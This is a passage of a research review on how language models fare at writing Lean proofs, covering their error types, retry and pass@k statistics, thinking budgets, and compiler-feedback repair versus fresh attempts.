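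Yuan and colleagues reproduce an attempt at the group problem in which DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an older specialised prover, got stuck repeating `apply Eq.symm`. This command swaps the two sides of an equation, so using it twice restores the original goal.

Yuan and colleagues also asked four models directly whether Lean would accept snippets of code from James Hanson's collection of "junk theorems", which compile but look absurd. Lean functions have to return something for every input, so Lean can prove, for example, that the first element of an empty list is 0. In a separate conversation, the models had to explain what each snippet proved, and the researchers graded the explanations by hand from 0 to 2.

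| Model | Average score for explanation | Correctly said that the code compiles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.00 | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.91 | 4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.51 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 18% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was tested on Lean snippets that all compile but were deliberately written to look wrong. It understood nearly all of the tricks in them, yet predicted that 96% of the snippets would fail. Understanding what Lean code means and knowing whether it will compile therefore seem to be different skills, at least for this model. But because every snippet looks wrong and compiles, the test mainly measures a bias against strange code. A failed first attempt usually involves the opposite mistake, where the code looks fine but doesn't compile.

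The mix of causes changes as models improve. Requena and colleagues found that, within both the Claude and the Gemini families, the stronger model made fewer import, name and syntax errors but had about as many failed tactics and unsolved goals, or more. If this trend continued through 2026, a smaller share of current models' failures should come from wrong names, and a larger share from wrong predictions about the proof state. Some goals may instead remain unsolved because the model had no valid argument for that part of the theorem.

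### Is the mathematics missing?

The model may write bad Lean because it doesn't know how to prove the theorem. The obvious test is to give it a correct proof in ordinary language and see whether its Lean improves.

Kung and colleagues did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Lean-IMO-Bench. As before, the model got 128 independent attempts at each problem, without tools.

| | Statement only | Statement and correct informal proof |
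|---|---|---|
| Basic set, solved at least once in 128 attempts | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Basic set, average attempt | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Advanced set, solved at least once in 128 attempts | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Advanced set, average attempt | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The written proofs made almost no difference. The one visible change was on the Advanced set, where the averages correspond to roughly 8 successful attempts out of 128 without the proof and 31 with it. Since 3.3% of 30 problems is one problem, all of these successes came from a single problem in each condition. The proof may have made an already solvable problem easier, but it didn't increase the number of problems solved.

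The data Kung and colleagues cite do not fully support their conclusion that mathematical reasoning is not the bottleneck. They argue that the model can already solve these problems in natural language, but the scores they cite are from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 55.2% on the Basic set and 17.6% on the Advanced set. The Advanced score is weak evidence that a model can solve olympiad problems in natural language.

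The unchanged scores also have a second explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro might have been unable to find many of these proofs and also unable to write them in Lean, so giving it the arguments would still leave it unable to write the proofs. The experiment shows that having the argument was not enough, but not that the model already had it.

Turning an informal proof into a Lean proof also takes a lot of work that isn't exactly about Lean. An olympiad solution skips steps that any trained reader can fill in, and the model has to fill them in even when it is given the solution. This work could be called either mathematics or formalization.

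*MathAdv* tests related skills on the same material. Yuan and colleagues turned some of the problems into questions with a definite answer, such as "compute the expected time" instead of "prove that the expected time equals this formula". For most problems, they also wrote a multiple-choice question about which theorem or idea is most useful.

| Model | Lean proof | Direct answer | Multiple choice |
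|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.9% | 58.0% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |

All three models were usually far better at picking the right idea for a proof than at proving the theorem in Lean. GPT-5.4 picked the right idea for 86% of the topology questions and 88% of the complex analysis questions, but proved no theorems in either subject. In linear algebra, it picked the right idea only 70% of the time but proved 35% of the theorems. Yuan and colleagues suggest that differences between subjects may reflect the models' training data and how much of each subject Lean's library covers.

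Lean accounts for less of the failure than these gaps suggest. Calculating an answer is often easier than proving it, and recognising the right theorem in a list is easier still. The direct-answer questions cover only 81 of the 321 problems, and 25 of those 81 are calculus. Yuan and colleagues also capped most Lean attempts at 8,192 tokens, which leaves little room for a proof if the model reasons at length first.

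Their reading of the failed proofs is more informative. They found four recurring patterns:

- The proof follows a sensible plan but skips a case, proves something weaker, or treats a hard step as done.
- The model uses a tactic that can't do the job.
- It cites a lemma that doesn't exist.
- It repeats a command without getting anywhere.

Yuan and colleagues don't say how often each pattern occurred. Only the skipped cases and weaker claims could count as bad mathematics, and even in those cases the plan was often reasonable.

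One failed proof can contain several kinds of mistake, as GPT-5.4's attempt at the group problem did. In this problem, exactly two of x³, x⁵ and x⁹ are equal, and the task is to show that x¹³ has order 3, meaning that 3 is the smallest positive n for which (x¹³)ⁿ = 1. The model correctly planned to show that x³ = 1, but in the case x³ = x⁵, it cancelled x³ and treated the result as x³ = 1 instead of x² = 1. Because of this mathematical error, the proof would have been wrong even if all its Lean had been fixed. The model also misused `pow_card_eq_one`, as described above, and used `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, to conclude that a number that divides 3 and isn't 1 must be 3. This conclusion is true, but `omega` can't derive it because it is a fact about divisors.

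Yuan and colleagues also found that hints can help, which complicates the interpretation of Kung's experiment. When they added the correct multiple-choice answers to the Lean prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher, but two versions of Goedel-Prover, a specialised prover, scored lower. The hints may have given the general-purpose models a mathematical idea they lacked. They may also have pointed the models to a theorem in Mathlib, in which case the hints helped with the library as much as with the mathematics.

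### Proofs without Mathlib

Another way to separate the two causes is to test models on proofs that don't depend on Mathlib. If models failed mainly because they couldn't remember the library, they should do well when the prompt contains everything they need.

In the Natural Number Game, a teaching tool, players prove facts about addition and multiplication from a few axioms, with a small set of tactics and without Mathlib. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) gave models the game's 68 theorems, along with all the definitions and earlier results they could use. Li then kept the logic the same but gradually replaced the names with random characters, until `add` and `succ` became meaningless strings. Each model got five single attempts at each theorem at each of six noise levels, one of which kept the original names.

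Accuracy fell significantly for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-Prover-V2, all of which Li classes as having reasoning capabilities. All five models took longer to answer.

Some models therefore rely partly on familiar names to prove theorems. A model can infer what a lemma does from a name like `add_comm`, and recall proofs in which it has appeared. The reasoning models could apparently work this out from the definitions, though it took them longer. But GPT-5's result was not far from significance (p = 0.086), and a modest drop might not show up in 68 elementary theorems. The models may also have been slower simply because random strings take more tokens to read and write than ordinary words.

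Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs with Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, removed almost everything that makes Lean hard to remember. Most of their benchmark, ProofGrid, uses a tiny language for proofs in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The language has no library, and its rules fit in a short prompt. They tested 24 models released between late 2024 and spring 2026.

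Models still failed often, and forgotten lemma names can't explain these failures. On the proof-writing task in the simplest division, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. In a harder division, OpenAI's o3 scored 22% and o4-mini scored 6%.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proof checker is more forgiving than Lean. It tolerates small deviations in form and looks for the first real error, which helps to distinguish a bad plan from a badly executed one. Using this checker, they found that leading models often had a surprisingly good strategy but made mistakes in carrying it out. The models would often reject the same faulty inferences when shown them on their own.

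That fits the all-or-nothing explanation well. A model that can tell a bad step from a good one may still write a bad step somewhere in a long proof, and a single bad step makes the proof fail. But this doesn't explain every failure in ProofGrid. No model had solved its hardest tasks by spring 2026, and some of those require reasoning about how the many parts of a problem fit together. On those tasks, the models seem to lack the argument, or at least a reliable way to find it.

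### When Lean is the obstacle and when the argument is

For short, familiar facts, the difficulty is usually in writing the proof in Lean. As in the algebra example, the model can state a correct proof immediately but then gets a tactic, a name or a bracket wrong.

LEAP's results give a rough estimate for olympiad problems, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had to do both the mathematics and the Lean. Of the problems that the same model had failed in all 128 single attempts, it solved 19 of the 24 Basic ones and at least 16 of the 29 Advanced ones with LEAP. The model could evidently find the argument in those cases, but it may not have had it during its single attempts, because a LEAP run is long and gives the model many chances to drop a bad plan and look for a better one.

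Most of LEAP's remaining failures were in geometry and probably have more to do with Lean than with the model's mathematics. The six in combinatorics could have either cause. Researchers could test this by giving the model both a correct written proof and the tools. If it then succeeded, it had failed before because it lacked the mathematical argument.

AutoformBench comes close to that experiment for advanced mathematics, since its models had both the tools and the source's proof. For 59 theorems, all nine models failed to write out the argument in full, together with the background theory that Mathlib lacks. Finding the main argument can't have been the obstacle, since they already had it.

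## How much do more attempts and more thinking time achieve on their own?

Extra attempts help a lot with theorems that a model already has a fair chance of proving, but very little with others, and most problems on hard benchmarks have been of the latter kind. Longer thinking has helped some models and not others, but the main Lean experiment on it used a scaffold, so we don't know how much it would improve a single attempt.

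### The arithmetic of independent attempts

Suppose a model has probability p of proving a particular theorem in one attempt. Then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 10%, this comes to 65% for ten attempts and 99.5% for 50. If p is 0.1%, it comes to 1% for ten attempts and 5% for 50.

Retries work poorly on long proofs because each new attempt has to get every step right again. With 20 attempts, the hypothetical model that gets each step right 95% of the time would raise its chance of completing a 40-step proof from 13% to 94%. For a 270-step proof, its chance in a single attempt is about one in a million, and even 1,000 attempts would raise that only to about 0.1%.

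Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a sample of attempts. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex. If c of n attempts at a problem succeed, and n is at least k, the estimate for that problem is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

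Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average estimate over all problems.

For example, suppose one attempt out of 50 succeeds and we want pass@20. A random choice of 20 attempts includes the successful one 20 times out of 50, so the estimate is 40%. Putting the observed success rate of 2% into the first formula instead gives 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average.

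If n equals k, the estimator is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, which is still unbiased but can be noisy. A problem with a 1-in-128 chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, so it could easily count as solved in one test and unsolved in the next.

Retries also work better if the attempts differ from each other. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A higher temperature makes a typical attempt worse but the set of attempts more varied, and only one of them has to be right.

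### Picking out the correct attempt

Pass@k is the score a model would get if an oracle chose its best attempt out of k, but most fields have no oracle. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "coverage", the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, from "precision", how reliably someone can find the correct attempt.

Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, answered ordinary mathematics questions up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But majority voting and models trained to score answers often failed to pick out the correct answer, and the largest improvement in accuracy with these methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

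*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports the same problem with newer methods. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage on a set of hard geometry problems from 60.3% to 68.9%, while the accuracy of the selected answers stayed at about 38%.

Lean's kernel picks out the correct proofs, so any gain in coverage is a gain in proved theorems. Brown's team also tested Llama models on 130 formal problems from miniF2F. Given enough attempts, both the 8-billion- and the 70-billion-parameter versions solved more problems than GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did in a single attempt. For the same amount of computation, the smaller Llama always solved more of these problems than the larger one, because it could make more attempts.

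The check has to be strict because more attempts also mean more chances for a bad proof to pass through a loophole. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a family of specialised provers, counts an attempt as successful only if it compiles without `sorry` or similar gaps and contains the original statement word for word.

### What 128 attempts did for Gemini 3.1 Pro

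LEAP's baseline results show that an average success rate can be a misleading guide to how many problems repeated attempts will solve. On the 30 Basic problems of Lean-IMO-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4.6% of its single attempts and solved six problems with 128 attempts at each. If it had a 4.6% chance on every problem, 128 attempts would solve each one with probability 1 − 0.954¹²⁸, or 99.8%, so it should have solved all 30, or perhaps 29.

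An average of 4.6% over 3,840 attempts is about 177 successes, all on those six problems. The model made 768 attempts at those six, so it succeeded on them about 23% of the time. It failed all 3,072 attempts at the other 24 problems.

The 23% is an average over the six problems. Kung and colleagues don't report rates for individual problems, so the model may have proved one of the six almost every time and another only once. If every problem had a 23% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved any given problem with probability 93%, and most of the remaining 118 would have been unnecessary.

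A record of 128 failures also doesn't mean that the model's chance is zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that n attempts are too few to measure success rates below about 1/n. A problem with a 1% chance per attempt would still produce 128 failures in a row 28% of the time. Combining all 24 problems gives a tighter estimate. If each had even a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt, the probability of no successes in 3,072 attempts would be only about 5%, so the chance was probably below 1 in 1,000 for most of them.

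If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, it takes about 700 attempts to have an even chance of at least one proof, whereas LEAP proved 19 of those 24 problems with the same model in at most two runs each.

The Advanced set has the same pattern. Gemini's average success rate was 0.2%, which would give about seven solved problems out of 30 if all were equally difficult for it, but it solved only one. Specialised training didn't help either. With 128 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 10% of the Basic set and none of the problems in the Advanced set or the 2025 Putnam.

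This doesn't seem limited to olympiad problems or to one model. Requena and colleagues tested four models on PutnamBench and found a pass@20 of around 5% for each, estimated from 50 attempts per problem. Repeated attempts helped only with the easier theorems, and the models hardly ever proved the most difficult ones.

### Returns from thousands of attempts

Developers of specialised provers have given their models far more attempts than this, partly because the models are small enough to run cheaply. In the table below, the miniF2F and PutnamBench figures come from Leang's team, and the FATE figures come from the comparison by Requena's team. FATE-M, FATE-H and FATE-X are sets of algebra problems, listed here from easiest to hardest.

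| Prover | Benchmark | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | miniF2F test set | 89.8% (32) | 93.0% (2,048) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | miniF2F test set | 88.1% (32) | 92.2% (8,192) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | miniF2F test set | 82.4% (32) | 88.9% (8,192) |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | PutnamBench | 7.1% (32) | 13.8% (2,048) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | PutnamBench | 3.3% (32) | 7.0% (1,024) |
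| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | FATE-M | 25.3% (1) | 62.7% (64) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | FATE-H | 0.4% (1) | 3.0% (64) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | FATE-X | not reported | 0.0% (64) |

The numbers in brackets are attempts per problem. Each attempt is a fresh proof, so the table leaves out scores that count a whole run as one attempt, such as the pass@32 results in *OProver* (2026).

The FATE results show most clearly when retries help. On FATE-M, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 often succeeded on its first attempt, and 63 more attempts raised its success rate by 37 percentage points. On FATE-H, the same number of extra attempts added less than three points, and on FATE-X, the model proved none of the problems in 64 attempts.

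On miniF2F, the first 32 attempts solve nearly every problem that these provers can solve. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B needed 256 times as many attempts to gain four percentage points, or ten problems out of 244. The models also share many of the remaining failures. Leang's team compared four provers, two of their own and two Goedel models, and found 22 problems that none of them solved. Half of these come from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

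PutnamBench leaves more room for improvement, and the gains continue but slow down. Pythagoras-Prover-32B proved 48 of the 672 theorems with 32 attempts per theorem, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048. The first doubling added 11 theorems, and the next four added an average of about seven each. The last added five and took roughly 600,000 further attempts at the 584 theorems still unproved.

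Schaeffer and colleagues explain why returns diminish even though the simple formula predicts rapid progress. On any one problem, the probability of having no proof falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, seven attempts bring that probability below 1%. But a benchmark mixes problems with very different chances of success. The model solves the easy ones almost immediately, so further gains depend on the hard ones.

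For instance, suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems. The average share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1), so getting below 1% takes 100 attempts instead of seven. Schaeffer's team prove that if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like pᵇ⁻¹, the negative logarithm of pass@k shrinks like k⁻ᵇ for large k. The even spread is the case b = 1, and a smaller b means that more problems have a p close to zero and progress is slower.

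Such a curve could help predict the results of 10,000 attempts from the first 100, but it fits some tasks better than others. Schaeffer's team found that their theory fitted well on ordinary mathematics questions and on attempts to get around models' safety training. When Brown and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to several benchmarks, the fit was worst on the Lean problems from miniF2F. Extrapolation is also impossible without any initial successes. In Brown and colleagues' programming tests, the older Pythia models solved none of the problems in one competition benchmark, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

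### Thinking longer before answering

A model can also spend more computation on one attempt by reasoning longer before it writes the proof. Pythagoras-Prover generated an average of about 18,700 tokens per attempt on PutnamBench, including reasoning.

Provers do worse when their token limit is too low. Leang and colleagues retrained their 4-billion-parameter prover on examples of at most 4,096 tokens and limited its answers to 8,192 tokens, and its performance on miniF2F dropped by a large amount. Because they changed both the training and the answer limit, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time. It also doesn't show how much a model gains from extra thinking once it has enough tokens to finish.

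The best Lean evidence on the effect of thinking time comes from Requena and colleagues, who varied the thinking settings of four models inside AxProverBase. They gave the two Claude models budgets of 2,000, 10,000 and 32,000 tokens. The Gemini models have named levels instead, such as "low" and "high".

Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving up to the largest thinking budget. Raising its budget from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens had the same effect as doubling the number of iterations, at significantly lower cost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved with more thinking, but levelled off at 10,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash did no better on "low" than on "minimal", but improved on a higher setting. Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on "low" and "high".

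Thinking was cheaper than iterating, perhaps partly because each new iteration sends the model its notes, its last attempt and the compiler's errors again. Input of this kind made up over 70% of all tokens in AxProverBase's benchmark runs.

Thinking time could have a smaller or larger effect in a single attempt than it did in these results. The thinking budget applied to every proposal in a loop of up to 50, and after the first proposal, the model had error messages to think about. Some of the benefit may have come from interpreting those errors better, which is impossible in a single attempt. But careful checking could matter more in a single attempt, because the model can't fix anything afterwards.

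A search in early December 2026 found no experiment that varied thinking time for single Lean proofs. The nearest comparison is in programming, where *Interaction Scaling* (2026) reports that a model solved 11 of 15 hard tasks in single attempts, and 13 when it reasoned more and used about three times as many tokens. With a second model call to review its drafts, it solved 14 and used fewer tokens than with more reasoning alone. This is very weak evidence for Lean. The gain from more thinking was two tasks in one run, and the single-attempt score varied by about one task between runs.

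Tests of newer models on formal proofs also involve many requests per problem. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) covers proofs in TLA+, a language for specifying computer systems. Every model tested at several effort settings, including OpenAI's Sol and Astra, did best at maximum effort, but low and high effort sometimes gave similar results. Astra had the same success rate at both, and Sol did slightly better at low effort because of a single problem.

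More thinking reduced the work on some of these problems but added to it on others. High and maximum effort needed about half as many requests as low effort on one problem that Sol could prove at every setting, and high effort was the cheapest overall. More effort led to both more reasoning per request and more requests on another problem, which Sol never proved.

More thinking time also failed to improve Gemini's performance at grading proofs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs written in ordinary language. Its rate of agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84% when it did about four times as much reasoning. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% at its lowest reasoning setting to 84% at its highest. Grading proofs is a different task from writing them, but these results also suggest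 that the value of extra thinking depends on the model.

A higher budget may not make a model think more, since the budget is only a maximum. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 used a median of 387 thinking tokens per turn with a budget of 4,000, and 420 with a budget of 32,000. In Requena's experiment, higher budgets generally cost more, so those models probably did use at least part of the extra allowance. But a test that reports only the budget could easily appear to show that thinking has no effect when the amount of thinking barely changed.

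Token counts can also make longer reasoning look less useful than it is. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 typically spent four to six times as many reasoning tokens on items it got wrong as on items it got right. The paper takes this as a sign that longer reasoning has limited potential. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if the model thought longer about harder problems, and it might have failed on some of the items it got right if it had thought less. Testing this would require giving the same model the same theorems, allowing it different amounts of thinking, and checking how much it used.

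## Does the compiler's feedback help more than starting again?

Strong general-purpose models have usually proved more theorems by revising a failed proof in response to Lean's errors than by writing fresh proofs. But in the most carefully controlled experiment on this question, which tested two smaller models, the models often did worse after seeing their own failed proof.

A model that succeeds on its second attempt after reading an error message might have succeeded without the message. To test whether the feedback helps, we should therefore compare revised proofs with fresh ones that use about as much compute.

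### Comparisons that favour feedback

Requena and colleagues built AxProverBase one component at a time and tested each version with Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 PutnamBench problems. The first version to use feedback had no search tools or memory. After a failure, the model saw only its latest attempt, including its reasoning and Lean's response, and then wrote a new proof. Adding this feedback improved the results more than adding memory or search did later. The gains shrank in later rounds, partly because the model tended to repeat its errors.

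Kung and colleagues tested the part of LEAP that writes whole proofs, without the part that splits theorems into lemmas. With one draft and up to 20 revisions per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 of the 30 Basic problems in Lean-IMO-Bench (36.6%), compared with six (20.0%) when it made 128 fresh attempts at each. Revision therefore solved at least five problems that all 128 fresh attempts had failed to solve, with about a sixth as many proofs.

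Feedback may not explain that whole gain, because this part of LEAP also drafts an informal proof and searches Mathlib. The search may well have helped, but the informal draft probably didn't, since correct written proofs hadn't increased the number of problems the same model solved without tools.

In the same test, Goedel-Prover-V2 fell from three problems solved (10.0%) to two (6.6%). A difference of one problem is too small to show that feedback hurt it, but the model clearly didn't benefit the way Gemini did.

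*What Helps Agentic Lean Provers?* (Ammanamanchi) reports a smaller effect on a fixed set of 100 Lean tasks. Gemini solved none of them in one attempt and three when allowed eight fresh attempts at each. With compiler feedback and the same limit of eight, it solved five to eight tasks in each of four runs, only two to five more than with fresh attempts. In many of the unsuccessful runs, the model kept investigating and never turned what it had found into a finished proof.

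Yuan and colleagues compared feedback with fresh attempts on *MathAdv*, keeping the total number of attempts fixed. When the models could revise for up to three turns, GPT-5.4 solved 44 of 320 problems (13.75%) instead of 29 (9.06%), and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 24 (7.50%) instead of 16 (5.00%). The scores without feedback are the same as the two models' pass@16 scores. Doubling the fresh attempts to 32 let GPT-5.4 solve only five more problems and DeepSeek-V3.2 only one more, so feedback helped both models more than another 16 attempts did.

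### An experiment that favours starting again

Results from earlier models already conflicted. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, recount that the developers of Baldur, a 2023 prover, found error messages crucial for repairing proofs. In 2024, Olausson and colleagues found that repairing programs, rather than proofs, brought only modest gains once they accounted for the compute it used, and that fresh attempts could match it.

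A typical repair prompt tells the model that it failed, shows the failed proof, adds the error message and asks for another try. Li and Li tested these parts separately. They collected one failed proof by Qwen3.6-27B, an open general-purpose model, for each of 167 hard miniF2F problems. They gave Qwen several versions of the prompt, with four attempts per version. Because the failed proof for each problem stayed the same, they could measure the effect of showing or hiding it. They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small specialised prover, on 137 of the problems, using that model's own failed proofs.

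The table gives the number of problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts.

| What the prompt contains besides the theorem | Qwen (167) | DeepSeek-Prover (137) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the task | 15 | 29 |
| A request for a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| The request and a notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Request, notice and error message | 41 | 30 |
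| Request, notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Request, notice, failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Request, notice, failed proof and another problem's error message | 27 | 12 |
| Request, notice and another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

The plain retry, in the second row, did at least as well as the full repair prompt with both models. With Qwen, the retry solved 45 problems and repair solved 40, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8.4 percentage points worse for repair to 2.4 points better. Qwen was also very sensitive to wording. When Li and Li put a sentence of random words before the request, it solved between 42 and 49 problems, depending on the words. With DeepSeek-Prover, repair did clearly worse than the retry, by 16.1 percentage points.

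Both models did worse when the prompt included their own failed proof. A failed proof of some other theorem did no clear damage, so a longer prompt or more bad Lean to read doesn't by itself explain the harm. When the models saw their own failed proof without the error message, 16.6% of Qwen's answers and 60.8% of DeepSeek-Prover's were exact copies of it, ignoring comments and spacing. With another theorem's proof in the prompt, they reproduced their own earlier proofs only 0.6% and 1.6% of the time.

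Copying is probably only part of the problem. When Li and Li added the correct error message, Qwen made 35 fewer exact copies in 668 answers and produced 70 more correct proofs. Even if every avoided copy had become a correct proof, those proofs would account for only half of the improvement.

The error message clearly helped Qwen when it could also see the failed proof. Qwen solved 40 problems with the right message and 27 with a similar message from another problem. Without the failed proof, the right message was no better than a wrong one, perhaps because an error is hard to interpret without the code that caused it. In Li and Li's results, repair did about as well as a fresh start for Qwen because the error message roughly made up for the harm of showing the failed proof, not because feedback was useless.

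### What happened over 64 attempts

In a second experiment, Li and Li ran each model ten times on each of 11 problems, with up to 64 attempts per run. The prompt included the earlier failed proofs, and the oldest were dropped when it became too long. Late in a run, Qwen's prompt typically contained its last seven failed proofs. For comparison, Li and Li also sampled 640 fresh proofs of each problem and calculated pass@k.

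| What the model sees | Qwen, 4 attempts | Qwen, 16 attempts | Qwen, 64 attempts | DeepSeek-Prover, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier attempts | 23.8% | 45.6% | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Earlier error messages only | 12.7% | 36.4% | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Earlier proofs and their errors | 25.5% | 36.4% | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Earlier proofs only | 10.9% | 15.5% | 22.7% | 24.5% |

For Qwen, repair did about as well as fresh attempts after four tries and then fell behind. Qwen had begun to repeat itself, and about two thirds of its attempts in the repair runs were exact copies of an earlier proof. It never exactly repeated an earlier proof when it saw only error messages.

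Repair's 44.5% is 18 points below the 62.8% for starting again, but this gap is uncertain because it is based on only 11 problems. The confidence interval runs from 41.8 points worse for repair to 5.3 points better. If any one problem is removed, repair is still behind by 12 to 25 points. For DeepSeek-Prover, repair is behind by about 51 points and is worse across the whole confidence interval.

A repair prompt also costs more, because it has to carry the earlier failures. An average repair attempt by Qwen used about 9,100 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens, while a fresh attempt used 115 and 2,700. Li and Li therefore also compared the two methods with equal token budgets:

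- With 200,000 tokens per run, counting input and output, repair was 25.9 points behind fresh attempts for Qwen and 73.5 points behind for DeepSeek-Prover. The Qwen result is borderline, because its confidence interval just excludes zero but a second statistical test gives p = 0.066.
- With 20,000 output tokens and no charge for input, Qwen did equally well with both methods, to within half a point. The interval is about 18 points either way.
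- With 5,000 output tokens, DeepSeek-Prover was still 28.2 points behind when it used repair.

Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, so the realistic comparison for Qwen lies between the first two results. Repair had no demonstrated advantage under any of these counts.

### Which errors a model can repair

Feedback helps most when the error is local. Yuan and colleagues found that it worked best on syntax errors and on errors in elaboration, the stage at which Lean fills in details the code leaves implicit and checks that the types fit. After the models had fixed these, more of the remaining failures were unsolved goals, misused theorems and type mismatches. Feedback didn't reliably fix proofs whose strategy was wrong or incomplete.

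The gains also varied by subject. GPT-5.4 solved three more problems each in logic, probability and real analysis, but no additional ones in calculus, combinatorics, complex analysis or topology.

Error messages differ in how much they help. In the algebra example from earlier, Lean's messages were enough for Claude to find the cause. An "unknown identifier" message shows that a name doesn't exist, but usually doesn't give the right one. Li and Li found 18 such messages among DeepSeek-Prover's failed proofs, all for names that were valid in the 2024 version of Mathlib and had since changed. Given both the failed proof and the error, the model used the rejected name again in 94% of its new attempts on these problems. It may not have learned the new name, in which case a library search would have helped more than another error message.

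In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) measured how often a model fixed each kind of error. They trained a version of Goedel-Prover-V2 to repair proofs and tested it on miniF2F problems that the original prover had failed to solve in 64 attempts.

| Error | Share of all errors | Share of occurrences fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved goals | 23.8% | 0.34% |
| `linarith` found no contradiction | 19.8% | 0.07% |
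| `omega` could not prove the goal | 10.9% | 0.12% |
| Unknown identifier | 1.9% | 1.38% |
| Failed to synthesize | 1.3% | 4.04% |

The last error usually means that Lean couldn't find a structure that the code relies on, such as an ordering for a type of number. The message shows which structure is missing, and the model fixed this error far more often than the others. `linarith` is a tactic for linear inequalities. When it fails, the proof may lack a fact it needs or the inequality may be false, and the message doesn't show which.

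All these rates are low, partly because the problems were the hardest in the set for this prover. A long search can still succeed at these rates because it attempts many repairs and needs only one complete proof.

### Training a model to repair proofs

*Compile to Compress* also provides evidence that models can learn to use feedback better. Li and colleagues started with two specialised provers, Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. They paired each prover's failed proofs with its successful proofs of the same theorems, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write an analysis that led from each failed proof to the correct one. They trained the provers on these examples and on an equal number of direct proofs. The provers then tried to repair their own failed proofs, and the successful repairs became further training data.

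In testing, the trained provers mixed repairs with fresh starts. At each step, the program chose at random between starting again and repairing one of the earlier failed proofs. For a repair, the prompt included only the chosen proof and its errors, so it didn't grow over time. In a second version, another model estimated which option was most promising.

As a control, Li and colleagues trained the same two provers on direct proofs alone, with about twice as many examples in total. The table gives the number of PutnamBench problems solved out of 660.

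| Training and method | Goedel, 64 attempts | Goedel, 256 attempts | Kimina, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prover, fresh attempts | 32 | 41 | 10 |
| Extra training on direct proofs, fresh attempts | 28 | 44 | 16 |
| Repair training, random mix of repairs and fresh starts | 63 | 104 | 21 |
| Repair training, guided mix | 63 | 110 | 25 |

The extra direct proofs helped only slightly, so the large gain for Goedel must come mainly from learning and using repair. The gain didn't require more tokens. With 256 attempts per problem, the original Goedel and the random mix each used about 980 million input and output tokens combined, though the random mix used more input and about half as much output.

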